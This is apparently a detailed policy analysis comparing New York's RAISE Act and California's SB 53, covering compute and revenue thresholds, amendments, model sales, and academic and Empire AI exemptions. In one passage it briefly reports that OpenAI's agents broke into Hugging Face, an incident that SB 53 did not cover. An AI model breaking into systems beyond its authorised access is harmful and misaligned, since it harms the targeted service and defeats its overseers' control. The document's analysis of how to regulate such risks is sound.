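| Compute cost | All computing used in training, at average market prices | The same, at average published prices | Final training run only, at average published prices |
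| Distilled models | All count as frontier models | All count as frontier models | Count only if they cost more than $5 million |
| Large developer | One frontier model above $5 million, and more than $100 million in total | The same | One frontier model, and more than $100 million in total |
| Developers that plan to become large | Write a safety protocol before training, publish it and send it to the Attorney General | Write one before training and send it to the state's homeland security division | No duty |
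| Yearly report of total compute cost | To the Attorney General | None | None |
| Yearly independent audit | Yes | Yes | No |
| Maximum penalty for breaching the safety duties | 5 percent of total compute cost, then 15 percent | $10 million, then $30 million | $10 million, then $30 million |

The duty on companies that planned to become large would have required a startup with no earlier models to have a safety protocol before it began training one for $150 million, although the protocol could leave out the detailed testing procedure. Under the passed version, the same startup had no duties until it had finished the model. It then needed a protocol before deploying the model, and the bill defined deployment to include most use inside the company.

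Moving the $5 million figure into the definition of a frontier model mostly helped companies that were already large. Under the March and 3 June versions, a distilled model was a frontier model even if it cost $500 to make, so a large developer needed a protocol for every small experiment it released. The move also changed which models counted toward a company's total spending. A company that had spent $6 million on one distilled model and $3 million on each of 32 others would have been large under the earlier versions, with a total of $102 million, but only the $6 million counted under the passed version.

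The new penalties were harsher for developers with total compute costs below $200 million and lighter for those above it. At $200 million, the two scales give the same maximums, because 5 percent is $10 million and 15 percent is $30 million. For a first violation, a developer that had spent $110 million faced a maximum of $5.5 million under the March text and $10 million from June. For one that had spent $2 billion, the maximum fell from $100 million to $10 million. The March version also based the fine on a figure reported by the company itself, which would have given the company a reason to underreport.

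Assembly Member Alex Bores, the bill's other sponsor, told Transformer (*An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*) that he had shown two drafts to the leading AI companies before introducing the bill, and that some had offered substantive comments. He did not say which changes resulted. Later summaries have also mixed up the bill's versions. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) says that a large developer under the original law needed a single frontier model with compute costs above $5 million, but this was true only until 9 June.

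### What happened when a model was sold

A test based on who trained a model leaves a gap if the developer can sell the model. A buyer that has trained nothing would have no duties without a special rule, and the seller would no longer have a model to deploy. All three versions of the bill therefore made the buyer "the large developer" once it had received full intellectual property rights, including the right to resell, and the seller had kept none.

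The condition was strict enough that a lab remained responsible if it sold an exclusive licence but kept ownership, or if it sold the model but kept the right to use a copy. Publishing a model's weights for anyone to download would not have shifted responsibility either, since the developer normally keeps its copyright and grants users a licence.

Read literally, the clause could have given a buyer more duties than the seller had. A company with a single distilled model that cost $6 million was not a large developer. But because the model was a frontier model, a company that bought all the rights to it would have become a large developer, even if it had never built AI. A court would probably have avoided this result by reading the clause as transferring the seller's existing duties to the buyer.

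The amended Act has no equivalent. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* requires a new disclosure statement when ownership of a frontier model changes, but only from large frontier developers, and a frontier developer is still someone who has trained such a model or started to. If a startup trains a frontier model and sells it outright to a bank with $50 billion in revenue, the bank can apparently release it without publishing even the basic transparency report. The bank would have to publish one if it did enough further training to become a frontier developer itself, which depends on whose compute counts. If the bank bought the whole startup, it would also have an affiliate with duties, but it can avoid that by buying only the model.

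### How revenue replaced spending

New York governors can negotiate changes to a bill after it passes, then sign it on condition that the legislature passes those changes in a second bill, called a chapter amendment. The legislature sent Hochul the RAISE Act on 9 December 2025, almost six months after passing it. By then she had proposed replacing its entire text with California's, with few changes. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* says she reportedly threatened to veto the bill if the legislature refused.

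The sponsors restored the 72-hour deadline for incident reports and secured a new state office to oversee the law and a requirement to describe safety measures in detail, but they did not recover the spending test. City & State New York's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) lists the test among the major components they lost, along with the ban on releasing unsafe models. The article notes that many AI developers raise millions or billions of dollars while having little or no revenue. Transformer had earlier given Safe Superintelligence, Ilya Sutskever's lab, as an example of a company that the spending test would probably cover and a revenue test would miss.

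Hochul signed the original bill on 19 December. In her signing memorandum, she complained that the bill "would impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity" (Berman and Oberfield, 2025, *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*). Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* quotes a longer extract, in which she described the changes: standardized safety frameworks, incident reports within 72 hours, allowances for models that an unaffiliated company has modified, and the new office. Neither extract mentions revenue or developer size.

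The original bill specified which costs to count, at what prices and on what date, while the revenue test that replaced it leaves "annual gross revenues" undefined. A lack of specificity is therefore a poor explanation for replacing the size test. That complaint better fits other parts of the bill, such as the requirement for "reasonable" protections that would "appropriately" reduce risk.

Hochul's other public reason, consistency with California, explains much more. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* quotes her saying that the law created a "unified benchmark" among the leading technology states. Industry groups had asked for this. Finger Lakes Public Radio (2025) quotes Julie Samuels, president of the lobbying group Tech:NYC, saying that copying California's law in New York would create a "de facto national standard". Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs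 sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) reports that technology lobbyists negotiated changes to bring the bill closer to SB 53, arguing that uniform state laws would give companies certainty.

New York probably adopted the revenue test because it came with California's text, which Hochul had taken as the starting point, and not because the state judged revenue a better measure than spending. California had raised the threshold to $500 million to address opposition to its own bill. New York did not strictly have to match California's test, since it kept a different reporting deadline and added its own disclosure statement. But a common size test saves companies more trouble than a common deadline would, because they only have to work out once which tier they are in.

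Some people involved suspected that money influenced Hochul's rewrite. The American Innovators Network, a lobbying group backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, had signed lobbying contracts in New York worth more than $250,000 and spent over $100,000 on digital advertising against the RAISE Act and other bills, according to Transformer. In the week that Hochul's proposal became public, Leading the Future, a political committee funded by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, launched an advertisement against Bores, who was running for Congress. One of Lapowsky's sources had a "gut reaction" that the committee had scared Hochul. Bores also attributed her rewrite to industry pressure, according to Fox News' *Dem state lawmakers blame Big Tech pressure*.

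This is weak evidence about Hochul's motives. Her spokesperson told Lapowsky that donations have no impact on government decisions, though a spokesperson would be expected to say this. But Hochul's campaign received money from both sides, since Bores had recently held a fundraiser that raised $250,000 for it. Lapowsky's sources also said that Tech:NYC had preferred some of the RAISE Act's language to California's during earlier talks with legislators, so the proposal went further than New York's technology lobby had asked.

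There is even less evidence that lobbyists cared specifically about the size test. The AI Alliance, an industry association that opposed the bill, complained to legislators about "outdated metrics", but its main objections were to impractical duties and liability for what users do with open models. Google and OpenAI would be large under either test, so they had little to gain from the change. They had more to gain from lower penalties and the removal of the ban on unsafe releases. Investors in labs with little revenue stood to benefit most from the new size test. That gives firms like Andreessen Horowitz a plausible motive, but it does not show that they asked for the change.

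The chapter amendment, S8828, reached the Senate's rules committee on 8 January 2026. The Senate passed it on 28 January and the Assembly on 11 March, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the result as a narrower class of large developers, which is right for labs with little revenue. The amendment also removed the distillation branch. But it widened the law by applying at least the basic duties to every developer of a general-purpose model above 10^26 operations. The lab in the earlier example, whose final run cost $90 million, would have had no duties under the original Act.

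### Was the original test ever in force?

New York's original compute-spending test was probably in force for about eight days. The bill containing it was to take effect on the ninetieth day after it became law. Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025, so it was due to take effect on 19 March 2026. S8828 moved the date to 1 January 2027, but that change took effect only when she signed it on 27 March. The Assembly had passed S8828 on 11 March, early enough to avoid the gap, but the legislature did not send it to her until 20 March.

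The secondary sources disagree about this. Berman and Oberfield expected the law to become enforceable 90 days after signing. Digital Policy Alert's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, including transparency obligations* says that the Act entered into force on 19 March, "with grace period". But it lists the duties in the amended version, so the entry may have been written without considering which text applied. The New York State Assembly's *New Laws Taking Effect* (2026) lists three other 2025 laws as taking effect on 19 March but omits the RAISE Act. The Assembly's staff may have omitted it because they knew the amendment was coming. Such a list cannot postpone a statute, and the wording of the two bills is much better evidence.

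On that wording, a company that met the spending test and deployed a new frontier model in New York between 19 and 26 March needed a published safety protocol, and faced a penalty of up to $10 million if it had none. New York's General Construction Law generally preserves penalties incurred before a statute's repeal, so the Attorney General could in theory still sue over those eight days. The company would reply that the legislature had voted to postpone the Act before it took effect, and a judge would probably have some sympathy for that argument.

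S8828 also left unclear whether the original Act is in force before 1 January 2027, when its repeal and replacement both take effect. The better reading is that the amendment suspended the Act from 27 March, since the legislature would otherwise have had no reason to change the starting date. But one could argue that the Act has been in force since it started on 19 March, because a new starting date cannot undo a start that has already happened.

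## Why add company size to a test about models?

California's legislature explained the size test in SB 53's opening findings, in an instruction to the Department of Technology, and in committee. Its reasons mostly concern what a developer can afford rather than how dangerous its models are.

In finding (k) of SB 53, California declares a need to track the frontier of AI research and warn people about "the very most advanced" systems, without burdening "smaller companies behind the frontier". This doesn't fully explain the revenue test, because a company behind the frontier presumably has no model above 10^26 operations and so is already exempt under the model test. The revenue test matters only to a small company that has trained a model above that threshold.

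Finding (n) comes closer. In it, the legislature acknowledges that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk "in the future", and that it may then need to pass another law. The wording implies that small companies' models do not pose such a risk yet. The findings include no specific evidence for this, but it was probably true in 2025 because few small companies had trained a model with anywhere near 10^26 operations.

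The clearest statement of purpose is in section 22757.14. When the Department of Technology reviews the definitions each year, it must aim for "frontier developer" to cover companies at the frontier and "large frontier developer" to cover those that are also "well-resourced". The revenue test is therefore meant to measure resources. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection gave the same explanation in September 2025, saying that the two tiers put stricter duties on "better-resourced" developers and keep a baseline for the rest. New York adopted the test along with California's text, so this is the closest thing to a rationale for its law too.

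### Can a small developer afford the duties?

The argument from resources needs three premises:

- Writing a risk framework, assessing models against it and reporting on internal use costs roughly the same for any frontier developer, whatever its revenue.
- A frontier developer with revenue of $500 million or less would struggle to pay that cost.
- The state should not impose a duty that a company would struggle to pay for, unless the public gains a lot from it.

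The second premise is currently weak, because a run of 10^26 operations costs roughly $95 million to $294 million at 2026 prices. If compliance takes ten specialists at $500,000 a year each, their combined cost of $5 million a year is 2.6 percent of the price of a $190 million training run. A company that can pay for the run can almost certainly pay for the specialists. *Regulating the AI Frontier*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, makes the general point that a rule aimed at the most compute-intensive models automatically exempts smaller developers, because those models cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars to train.

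The premise becomes more plausible as computing gets cheaper. If the price of an operation halved every two years, the $190 million run would cost about $12 million after eight years, and the same specialists would cost 42 percent as much as the run. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in computing, concludes from its projections that regulators who use a compute threshold must either handle a large number of qualifying models or raise the threshold over time. A revenue test that exempts few companies now could exempt many later. But by then those companies would be well behind the frontier, and raising the 10^26 threshold would exempt them more directly.

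The argument also assumes that revenue is a good measure of resources, which is doubtful for a lab that lives on investors' money.

### Ball and Ramakrishnan's case for regulating companies

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Dean Ball, who joined the White House science office soon afterwards, and the law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan made a more ambitious case for looking at companies. They think the characteristics of models are a poor trigger for regulation, and that the law should instead cover companies that spend heavily on AI and address each company's risky activities as a whole.

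Their sample text covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on research and development of advanced general-purpose AI in the last calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They offer the $1 billion figure only as an illustration. Because planned spending counts, a fast-growing lab would not get the long delay that SB 53's revenue test allows. They estimate that five to ten US companies are at the frontier.

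Much of Ball and Ramakrishnan's case is about the failings of compute thresholds. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained by reinforcement learning to reason before it answers. It outperformed other frontier models in mathematics and coding, and it did better still when it used more computing power to answer, which a count of training operations leaves out. OpenAI also released o1-mini, a much smaller version that could beat many frontier models in the same subjects. Ball and Ramakrishnan think o1-mini almost certainly fell below the threshold in SB 1047.

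They also argue that training compute is getting harder to count. Developers now restart failed runs from saved checkpoints and use models to generate training data for other models, and they may soon have models that keep learning after release. The law has to specify what counts in each case. Suppose a lab uses 7 × 10^25 operations to train a model and another 4 × 10^25 to generate the data for it. The model is below California's threshold if only the training counts, and above it, at 1.1 × 10^26, if the data generation counts too. SB 53 doesn't mention data generation. States could resolve such questions differently, and companies would have a reason to choose whichever method kept their models below the threshold.

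By comparison, Ball and Ramakrishnan expect the list of companies at the frontier to change slowly, and think legislators without technical training can follow it more easily. CSET's researchers are more positive about compute, which they consider relatively easy to define, measure and verify. Which side is right may depend on how developers improve their models. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, notes that when progress came mainly from larger pretraining runs (the initial training on huge amounts of text), regulators could follow it by tracking chips and energy, and could roughly predict what a run would produce. A count of operations becomes less informative as more progress comes from other methods.

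This is a good argument against relying on compute, but SB 53 still relies on it. A developer has to count its computing operations before its revenue matters, so the law keeps the difficulties of measuring compute and adds those of measuring revenue. Revenue is also a less direct sign of frontier development than the measure Ball and Ramakrishnan proposed, spending on AI research. A company that spends $1 billion a year on AI research is very likely trying to build advanced models, but a company with $1 billion in annual revenue may be a grocery chain.

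### Does risk belong to the company or the model?

The other half of the Carnegie paper is about dangers that no single model contains. A foreign government might steal a valuable training method, or an unvetted employee might sabotage a company's safety systems. A developer might also have one model that is a very capable agent but lacks dangerous knowledge of biology, and a weaker model that has it. Each might pass its own safety test, but the two could still be dangerous together.

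Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI companies to banks. Regulators supervise a bank as an institution because a failure in its procedures can suddenly make a safe product risky. The law can regulate a drug as a product because what its manufacturer does after shipping it doesn't usually make it more dangerous. Ball and Ramakrishnan think frontier AI is more like banking, since a developer keeps changing its systems, and a flaw in one model can spread to others it helps build or monitor.

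OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which supports the idea that serious risks can come from a company's internal work. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 did not cover the incident and that Senator Wiener considers this a mistake. The size test did not cause this gap, because OpenAI's revenue is far above $500 million.

It is harder to show that larger companies carry more of this kind of risk. A lab with 40 employees could easily have worse security than Google. It probably has fewer people checking what its agents do and nobody whose only job is to catch insider threats.

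Company size is better evidence of how far a failure would spread. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a system used by hundreds of millions of people, businesses and government agencies, and say one successful attack on it could make countless other systems malfunction. The same reasoning applies, up to a point, to deliberate misuse. If each user had a one in 100 million chance per year of causing a catastrophe with a model, the yearly chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 percent for a model with a million users and 95 percent for a model with 300 million.

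But that calculation assumes that dangerous users are spread evenly across models. Someone planning an attack would more likely look for the model with the weakest safeguards, which might well come from a small lab. Revenue therefore seems to be some evidence of risk from accidents and widespread failures, but much weaker evidence of risk from weapons or cyberattacks, which take up much of SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk.

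SB 53 adopts part of the company-wide approach, since a large developer's framework must cover internal governance and security as well as its models. But the security requirement covers only unreleased model weights, so a developer could apparently leave the theft of a training method out of its framework.

### Objections to regulating by company

Ball and Ramakrishnan raise two objections to their own proposal. One is that companies could evade a spending test by splitting up. A lab that spends $1.2 billion on AI research could divide the work among three companies that spend $400 million each, and none would reach the $1 billion threshold. They reply that courts and regulators already deal with such schemes in banking, bankruptcy and labour law, for example by treating companies under common control as one. They add that an attempt would be easy to spot because there are so few companies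 at the frontier. This seems right, and SB 53's affiliate rule is a version of the same remedy, though it is vague about what counts as control.

Ball and Ramakrishnan take the other objection more seriously. If dangerous capabilities spread widely, a model well behind the frontier might help someone make a biological weapon, and a law that covered only the biggest spenders would miss most of the danger. They answer that the most advanced developers would still need their own rules, because their systems would pose distinctive risks. They admit that they have no very good answer for everyone else, but suggest investing heavily in protecting critical infrastructure. They doubt that strict controls on who may possess a model would work without close international cooperation.

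The California legislature conceded much the same point in finding (n). Waiting works only if the state notices the change. Smaller frontier developers don't have to publish their risk assessments, so the evidence for a new law would have to come from incident reports, whistleblowers or outside researchers.

### Is a small company's model any safer?

Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist of the US Federal Trade Commission, made the most direct objection to the revenue test in *More on SB 53*, which he wrote while the bill awaited its final votes. He argues that if legislators are worried about what powerful models can do, the developer's revenue is irrelevant, since a model trained with 10^26 operations "doesn’t become safer because a lean startup trained it".

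A developer's revenue does not change what its model can do. Suppose two companies, one with $50 million in revenue and the other with $5 billion, train identical models on the same data, each using 2 × 10^26 operations. Both models can give a user the same help with a pathogen, but SB 53 requires only the larger company to publish how it assessed that danger.

The best defense of adding company size is that a law can consistently treat equally dangerous models differently, because it can also consider how much a duty burdens a developer and what the public learns from it. SB 53 is mostly about information. If five large labs publish risk assessments of models in this class, the state has a fair idea of what such models can do, and a sixth assessment from a startup adds less than the first did. If the assessment would also be harder for the startup to produce, exempting the startup could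 be reasonable even though its model is just as dangerous.

That reply works better for some duties than for others. From five labs' reports, the state might learn a good deal about whether models of a certain size can help with a cyberattack, but nothing about whether a sixth lab secured its weights or tested its model before release. Security and testing practices differ from company to company, and a lab with few staff and an urgent need for customers is one of the labs the state might most want to check. Because compliance costs little compared with a training run, Chilson's argument seems stronger for these duties.

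The inconsistency Chilson objects to could be fixed in either direction. Someone who takes catastrophic risk seriously could read his objection as a reason to extend the heavier duties to every frontier developer. Chilson would presumably prefer to relieve the large companies too, because he thinks the risks are small and the law's costs exceed its benefits for companies of every size. He also grants a practical case for the exemption, since compliance programmes are expensive and could protect incumbents from new competitors. But he advises companies that rely on the exemption to expect it to narrow or disappear once the political will exists.

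### Did the size test win votes?

Chilson attributes the exemption to "coalition-building" by Wiener rather than to any principle about risk. A supporter could defend it on that basis by arguing that a bill with heavy duties for startups would have failed, and that a law covering only a few rich companies is better than no law.

There is decent evidence that the bill's supporters wanted people to see it as a law for big companies. *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, a press release from Wiener's office dated 9 July 2025, said the duties applied to "the largest AI companies". The bill had no revenue condition then. Lawmakers added one later and raised it in response to opposition. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) likewise reports that the law became weaker after lobbying by the technology industry.

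It is much less clear that the revenue test decided the outcome. The bill was never short of votes in the legislature. It passed the Assembly Judiciary Committee 12 to 0 before it had a revenue condition, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, although committee votes are a weak guide to a bill's fate at the end of a session. The higher threshold also did not persuade the main trade groups to support the bill. The privacy committee's September analysis still lists the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress as opponents, and the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet as opposed unless the bill changed further. The analysis adds that some groups may not have had time to react to the latest amendments.

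Getting Newsom's signature was the bigger obstacle, since he had vetoed SB 1047. But his veto message gives little reason to exempt small developers. He complained that SB 1047 covered only the most expensive and largest models, and warned that "smaller, specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous". A revenue test makes a law even narrower, so this criticism applies more to SB 53 than to the bill he vetoed. He may have cared more about other changes, such as the removal of SB 1047's ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk.

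The law's narrow scope did win it some unexpected support. *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, from the libertarian Reason Foundation, defends the law on those grounds, while urging California to keep updating its definition of the frontier. So the size test may have helped the law slightly, but the legislature's own records don't allow a firmer conclusion. Even if the test was essential, that would explain why the law includes it without showing that small developers' models need less scrutiny.

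### "And" or "or"

Under both laws, a developer has the heavier duties only if it passes both the model test and the size test. Adding the size test therefore may exempt some developers that pass the model test, but it can't bring in any that fail it. If passing either test were enough, adding the size test could bring in more developers but couldn't exempt any.

The table shows who would have the heavier duties under each rule, with the size test set at $500 million in revenue.

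| Company | Largest training run | Revenue | Model test alone | "And" | "Or" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established lab | 2 × 10^26 | $2 billion | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| New lab | 2 × 10^26 | $50 million | Yes | No | Yes |
| Efficient lab | 8 × 10^25 | $2 billion | No | No | Yes |
| Small efficient lab | 8 × 10^25 | $50 million | No | No | No |
| Supermarket chain | None | $40 billion | No | No | Yes |

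Compared with using the model test alone, requiring developers to meet both tests leaves the new lab with only the basic duties and subjects no additional developers to the further ones. If meeting either test were enough, the further duties would also apply to the efficient lab, whose models may be just as capable as the established lab's.

An argument for adding size with "and" therefore has to show that some developers above the compute threshold don't need the heavier duties. The arguments from resources and from votes try to show this, but Ball and Ramakrishnan's arguments mostly support replacing the model test with a size test, or joining the two with "or". If training compute is a poor guide to danger, and companies create risks that their largest training run does not reveal, then the model test misses some risks. Requiring developers to meet a second condition as well cannot catch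 any of them.

They do mention, as one possibility, a rule much like SB 53's that would require both a 10^26-operation model and a certain level of annual spending. They also warn that any trigger based partly on models will keep some of the drawbacks of one based entirely on models.

A legislature that measures company size by total revenue more or less has to use "and". "Or" would be absurd, as the supermarket chain shows. Chilson cites a count of around 9,100 US companies with sales above $500 million in 2024, and nearly all of them would need a frontier AI framework despite having no frontier AI. "Or" could work with a measure tied to AI, such as the $1 billion in research spending from the Carnegie paper.

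### Large developers' smaller models

A second "and" in the laws matters more at present. A large frontier developer has the heavier duties only for models that pass the 10^26 test themselves, however high its revenue is. Its framework has to cover its "frontier models", it must publish a transparency report when it deploys a "frontier model", and its internal-use summaries concern its "frontier models" too.

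In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, which puts them below the threshold. Many took considerably fewer, according to a passage quoted in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. Kaplan added that outsiders had typically overestimated the figures, and that better algorithms have driven most of the recent growth in capabilities.

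Anthropic's revenue is far above $500 million, but neither law covers these models. If a Claude model took 8 × 10^25 operations to train, SB 53 does not require Anthropic to publish a transparency report for it, cover it in the framework, report incidents that involve it or send the state a summary of the risks of using it internally. This would still be true if Anthropic's revenue were ten times higher, or if California lowered the revenue threshold to zero. New York's Act will have the same gap when it takes effect in January.

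The statement covers most of the year's models, which suggests at least one exceeded the threshold. If so, Anthropic is a large frontier developer and has all the duties for that model. A commenter on backslashN's post guesses that the Mythos and Fable models exceeded the threshold and several Opus models did not, but Anthropic has not published a list.

Anthropic also may not count operations as the statute does. backslashN reports a clarification on Twitter that Kaplan's figure includes reinforcement learning and other later training, which SB 53 also counts. But the statute also counts training inherited from an earlier version of a model, so a series of small updates could eventually put a model over the threshold. Data generation could also raise the count. These details might matter for a few models near the threshold, but probably not for those that used considerably less computation.

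Anthropic may well publish safety information about its smaller models anyway. California acknowledges in finding (l) that major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily, and it encourages them to report incidents involving models below the threshold. But the legislature passed SB 53 because it thought voluntary reporting was inconsistent and insufficient. A promise about a smaller model may also be harder to enforce. A developer can be penalized for breaking its own framework, but the framework is a document about "catastrophic risk", which the statute defines in terms of frontier models, so the developer could argue that anything else it wrote there isn't binding.

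A company could stay outside both laws by training many models just below the compute threshold. Ten models at 9 × 10^25 operations each would take 9 × 10^26 in total, but the company would not be a frontier developer, even with revenue of $30 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending test would cover such a company because it adds up the whole research budget. Nothing suggests that Anthropic kept its models small to avoid the laws, since cheaper training is reason enough to do so.

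The legislature could have avoided part of this problem. The committee's analysis lists "excluding foundation models that do not meet the compute threshold" among the changes that narrowed SB 53 in September 2025. Before then, a developer apparently needed one model above 10^26 operations to come under the bill, and its duties then extended to its other foundation models. This is close to a design that the Carnegie paper recommends considering, in which one large model triggers rules about the developer's activities as a whole. The earlier bill would have covered most of the Claude models that Kaplan described, if Anthropic had trained at least one model above the threshold.

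The Department of Technology can now address the question in its first recommendations. Section 22757.14 requires it to keep the definition of a frontier model focused on models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". A definition that omits models that advanced the frontier is hard to reconcile with that requirement.

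## How are universities and public research computing treated?

New York's amended RAISE Act exempts universities in the state when they do academic research on AI. It also exempts all activities of Empire AI, the state's shared supercomputing project for researchers. The original Act exempted accredited universities anywhere in the world but did not mention Empire AI. California's SB 53 has no such exemptions. The table compares the original Act, section 1426 of the amended Act (as printed in the New York State Senate's *Exceptions* (2026)) and SB 53.

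| | Original RAISE Act | Amended RAISE Act | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exempt institutions | Accredited colleges and universities | Accredited colleges and universities "in New York state" | None |
| Exempt activity | Academic research | Academic research "regarding artificial intelligence models" | None |
| Public research computing | Not mentioned | Empire AI exempt without conditions | Plans for a public cluster, CalCompute, with no exemption |
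| Meaning of "person" | Nongovernmental only | Nongovernmental only | Not defined |

### What counts as academic research?

Both New York texts exempt a university only "to the extent" that it is engaging in academic research. The exemption depends on the activity, so the same university can be exempt for one project and covered for another. Suppose a New York university with revenue of $6 billion trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations to study how models learn to deceive people. It has no duties under the Act while it does that research. If it then sells subscriptions to the model, it is running a business and has the same duties as any other large frontier developer.

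The answer is less clear if the university publishes the model's weights alongside a paper. The university could argue that publication is part of the research because it lets other academics check the results. The state could reply that anyone can download the weights, including people with no interest in research. The university seems to have the better argument, though a weaker one if a company paid for the work and plans to use the model. The Act does not define academic research, but the regulator could probably do so by rule.

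The amended Act also narrowed the exemption by adding "regarding artificial intelligence models". A medical school that trains a general-purpose frontier model to study heart disease might now fall outside the exemption, because its research is arguably about heart disease. The school could plausibly argue that building such a model is also AI research, but it would not have needed that argument under the original text.

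Both states' laws define "deploy" to exclude giving a model to a third party mainly to develop or evaluate it, so a university could send its model to another laboratory for safety testing without publishing a transparency report.

Public universities may not need New York's exemption. Only a "person" can be a frontier developer, and the Act's list of persons ends with "any other nongovernmental organization". Unlike private universities such as Columbia and Cornell, the State University of New York (SUNY) could therefore argue that the Act does not cover it, even when it sells a model.

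### The effect of "in New York State"

The amended Act covers out-of-state developers whose models are used in New York, but its academic exemption covers only universities in New York. Suppose Columbia and Stanford each train a frontier model for research and put it online for free, and New Yorkers use both. Only Columbia can claim the exemption. Stanford's revenue is well above $500 million, so it would have all the duties of a large frontier developer. The University of Texas could release the same kind of model and probably have no duties under the Act, because it is a public body. The added words therefore mostly burden private universities in other states. A university based in Boston with a branch campus in Manhattan might argue that it is "in" New York, since the Act does not require a headquarters there.

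Some summaries omit this change. Morrison Foerster's says the exemption covers accredited colleges and universities engaged in academic research, but leaves out the geographical limit, which Cooley's includes.

Exempting only in-state universities could also create a constitutional problem. Under the dormant Commerce Clause, states may not discriminate against interstate commerce or burden it too heavily. MultiState suggests that restricting the Act to models with some connection to New York could help it survive such a challenge, but the university exemption still looks like discrimination. In 1997 the US Supreme Court struck down a Maine property-tax exemption that favoured charities serving mainly Maine residents, so Stanford could sue even though it is a nonprofit. New York might answer that it already oversees its own colleges in other ways. Stanford's argument seems reasonably strong,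 but the university would have little to challenge unless it developed a frontier model.

### Empire AI

New York law defines the Empire AI consortium as the nonprofit corporation created to build and manage the "institute", a state-owned computing facility at the University at Buffalo (the New York State Senate's *New York state empire artificial intelligence research program* (2024)). Section 1426 exempts the consortium and the institute without the words "to the extent", so the consortium would have no duties under the Act even if it trained a frontier model and sold it commercially.

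The exemption does not mention the consortium's members or the people who use its computers. SUNY's *Governor Hochul Announces Empire AI Beta Fully Online* (2026) lists ten members. Nine are universities, university systems or a medical school, and the tenth is the Flatiron Institute, a research institute within the Simons Foundation, a charity. If Columbia trained a model on Empire AI's machines, it could rely on the exemption for universities, but Flatiron could not because it is not a college.

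Companies may also use Empire AI's computers. The provision printed in the New York State Senate's *Empire AI consortium reports* (2024) requires the state's annual report on the project to count the small businesses that get access and name the project's private partners. Using an exempt consortium's computers would not make a company exempt, because the duties fall on whoever trains the model rather than the chips' owner. There may be a gap if Empire AI's own staff trained a model and gave it to a company to release, because the consortium would be exempt and the company would not have trained a frontier model.

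Similar projects elsewhere get no such treatment. The University of Kentucky has joined 14 other universities in a computing consortium, according to its *UK partners with regional universities in super intelligence computing consortium*. If the consortium set up a nonprofit corporation like Empire AI's and offered a frontier model to New Yorkers, the corporation would have at least the basic duties.

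### Joint projects, spin-offs and nonprofit labs

Suppose a New York university and a company train a model together, and each supplies 6 × 10^25 operations. The total is 1.2 × 10^26, which exceeds the 10^26 threshold, although neither partner reached it alone. The amended Act, like the original, treats partners acting together as one person, so the two are probably a frontier developer. The exemption covers universities but does not mention groups that include one. The company would therefore have to meet the duties, while the university could still claim the exemption for its own research. Both partners' revenue might also count toward the $500 million threshold, so a startup with $20 million in sales could become part of a large frontier developer by working with a rich university. SB 53 does not define "person", so in California each partner could more easily argue that it stayed below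 the compute threshold.

Loring (2026), in *New York's RAISE Act*, writes that universities are exempt only if they do not later transfer intellectual property to commercial entities. Neither version of the Act includes that condition. Loring may have been thinking of a rule in the original bill that made a buyer of all the rights to a model its large developer. Under that rule, the buyer took on duties, but the university kept its exemption. The amended Act dropped the rule.

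Under the amended Act, a university that sells its research model to a spin-off deploys it, because the sale makes the model available to a third party. A sale is hard to describe as research, so the university would probably owe a transparency report at that point. The spin-off, like the bank in the earlier example, could then apparently release the model without publishing anything. If the spin-off did enough further training to become a frontier developer itself, and the university controlled it, the university's revenue would also count, including tuition fees and hospital bills. That could make the spin-off "large" even if it had only ten employees.

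None of the three texts has an academic exemption for a nonprofit lab that is not a college. If such a lab trained a frontier model on an $80 million annual budget, it would have the basic duties in both states, even if it published every result and sold nothing. The same researchers doing this work at Cornell would have no duties in New York. The legislature may have used accreditation because regulators can check it easily, but it is a poor guide to whether research is academic.

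### Would a California university be a large developer?

Almost any California university that could afford to train a frontier model would be a large frontier developer, because the revenue test covers the whole institution and its affiliates. Suppose a private university takes in $300 million from tuition and research grants and controls a separately incorporated hospital with revenue of $2 billion, for a combined $2.3 billion. If the university trained a frontier model purely for research, it would have the heavier duties and could be fined for breaching them. A startup with $50 million in revenue that trained the same model to sell it would have only the basic duties.

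This result is odd for a test meant to identify "well-resourced" developers, since a hospital's income mostly pays for treating patients. But a university that could pay for a run of 10^26 operations could also afford to write a framework. The stronger objection is that California treats the university more strictly than the startup for reasons unrelated to AI.

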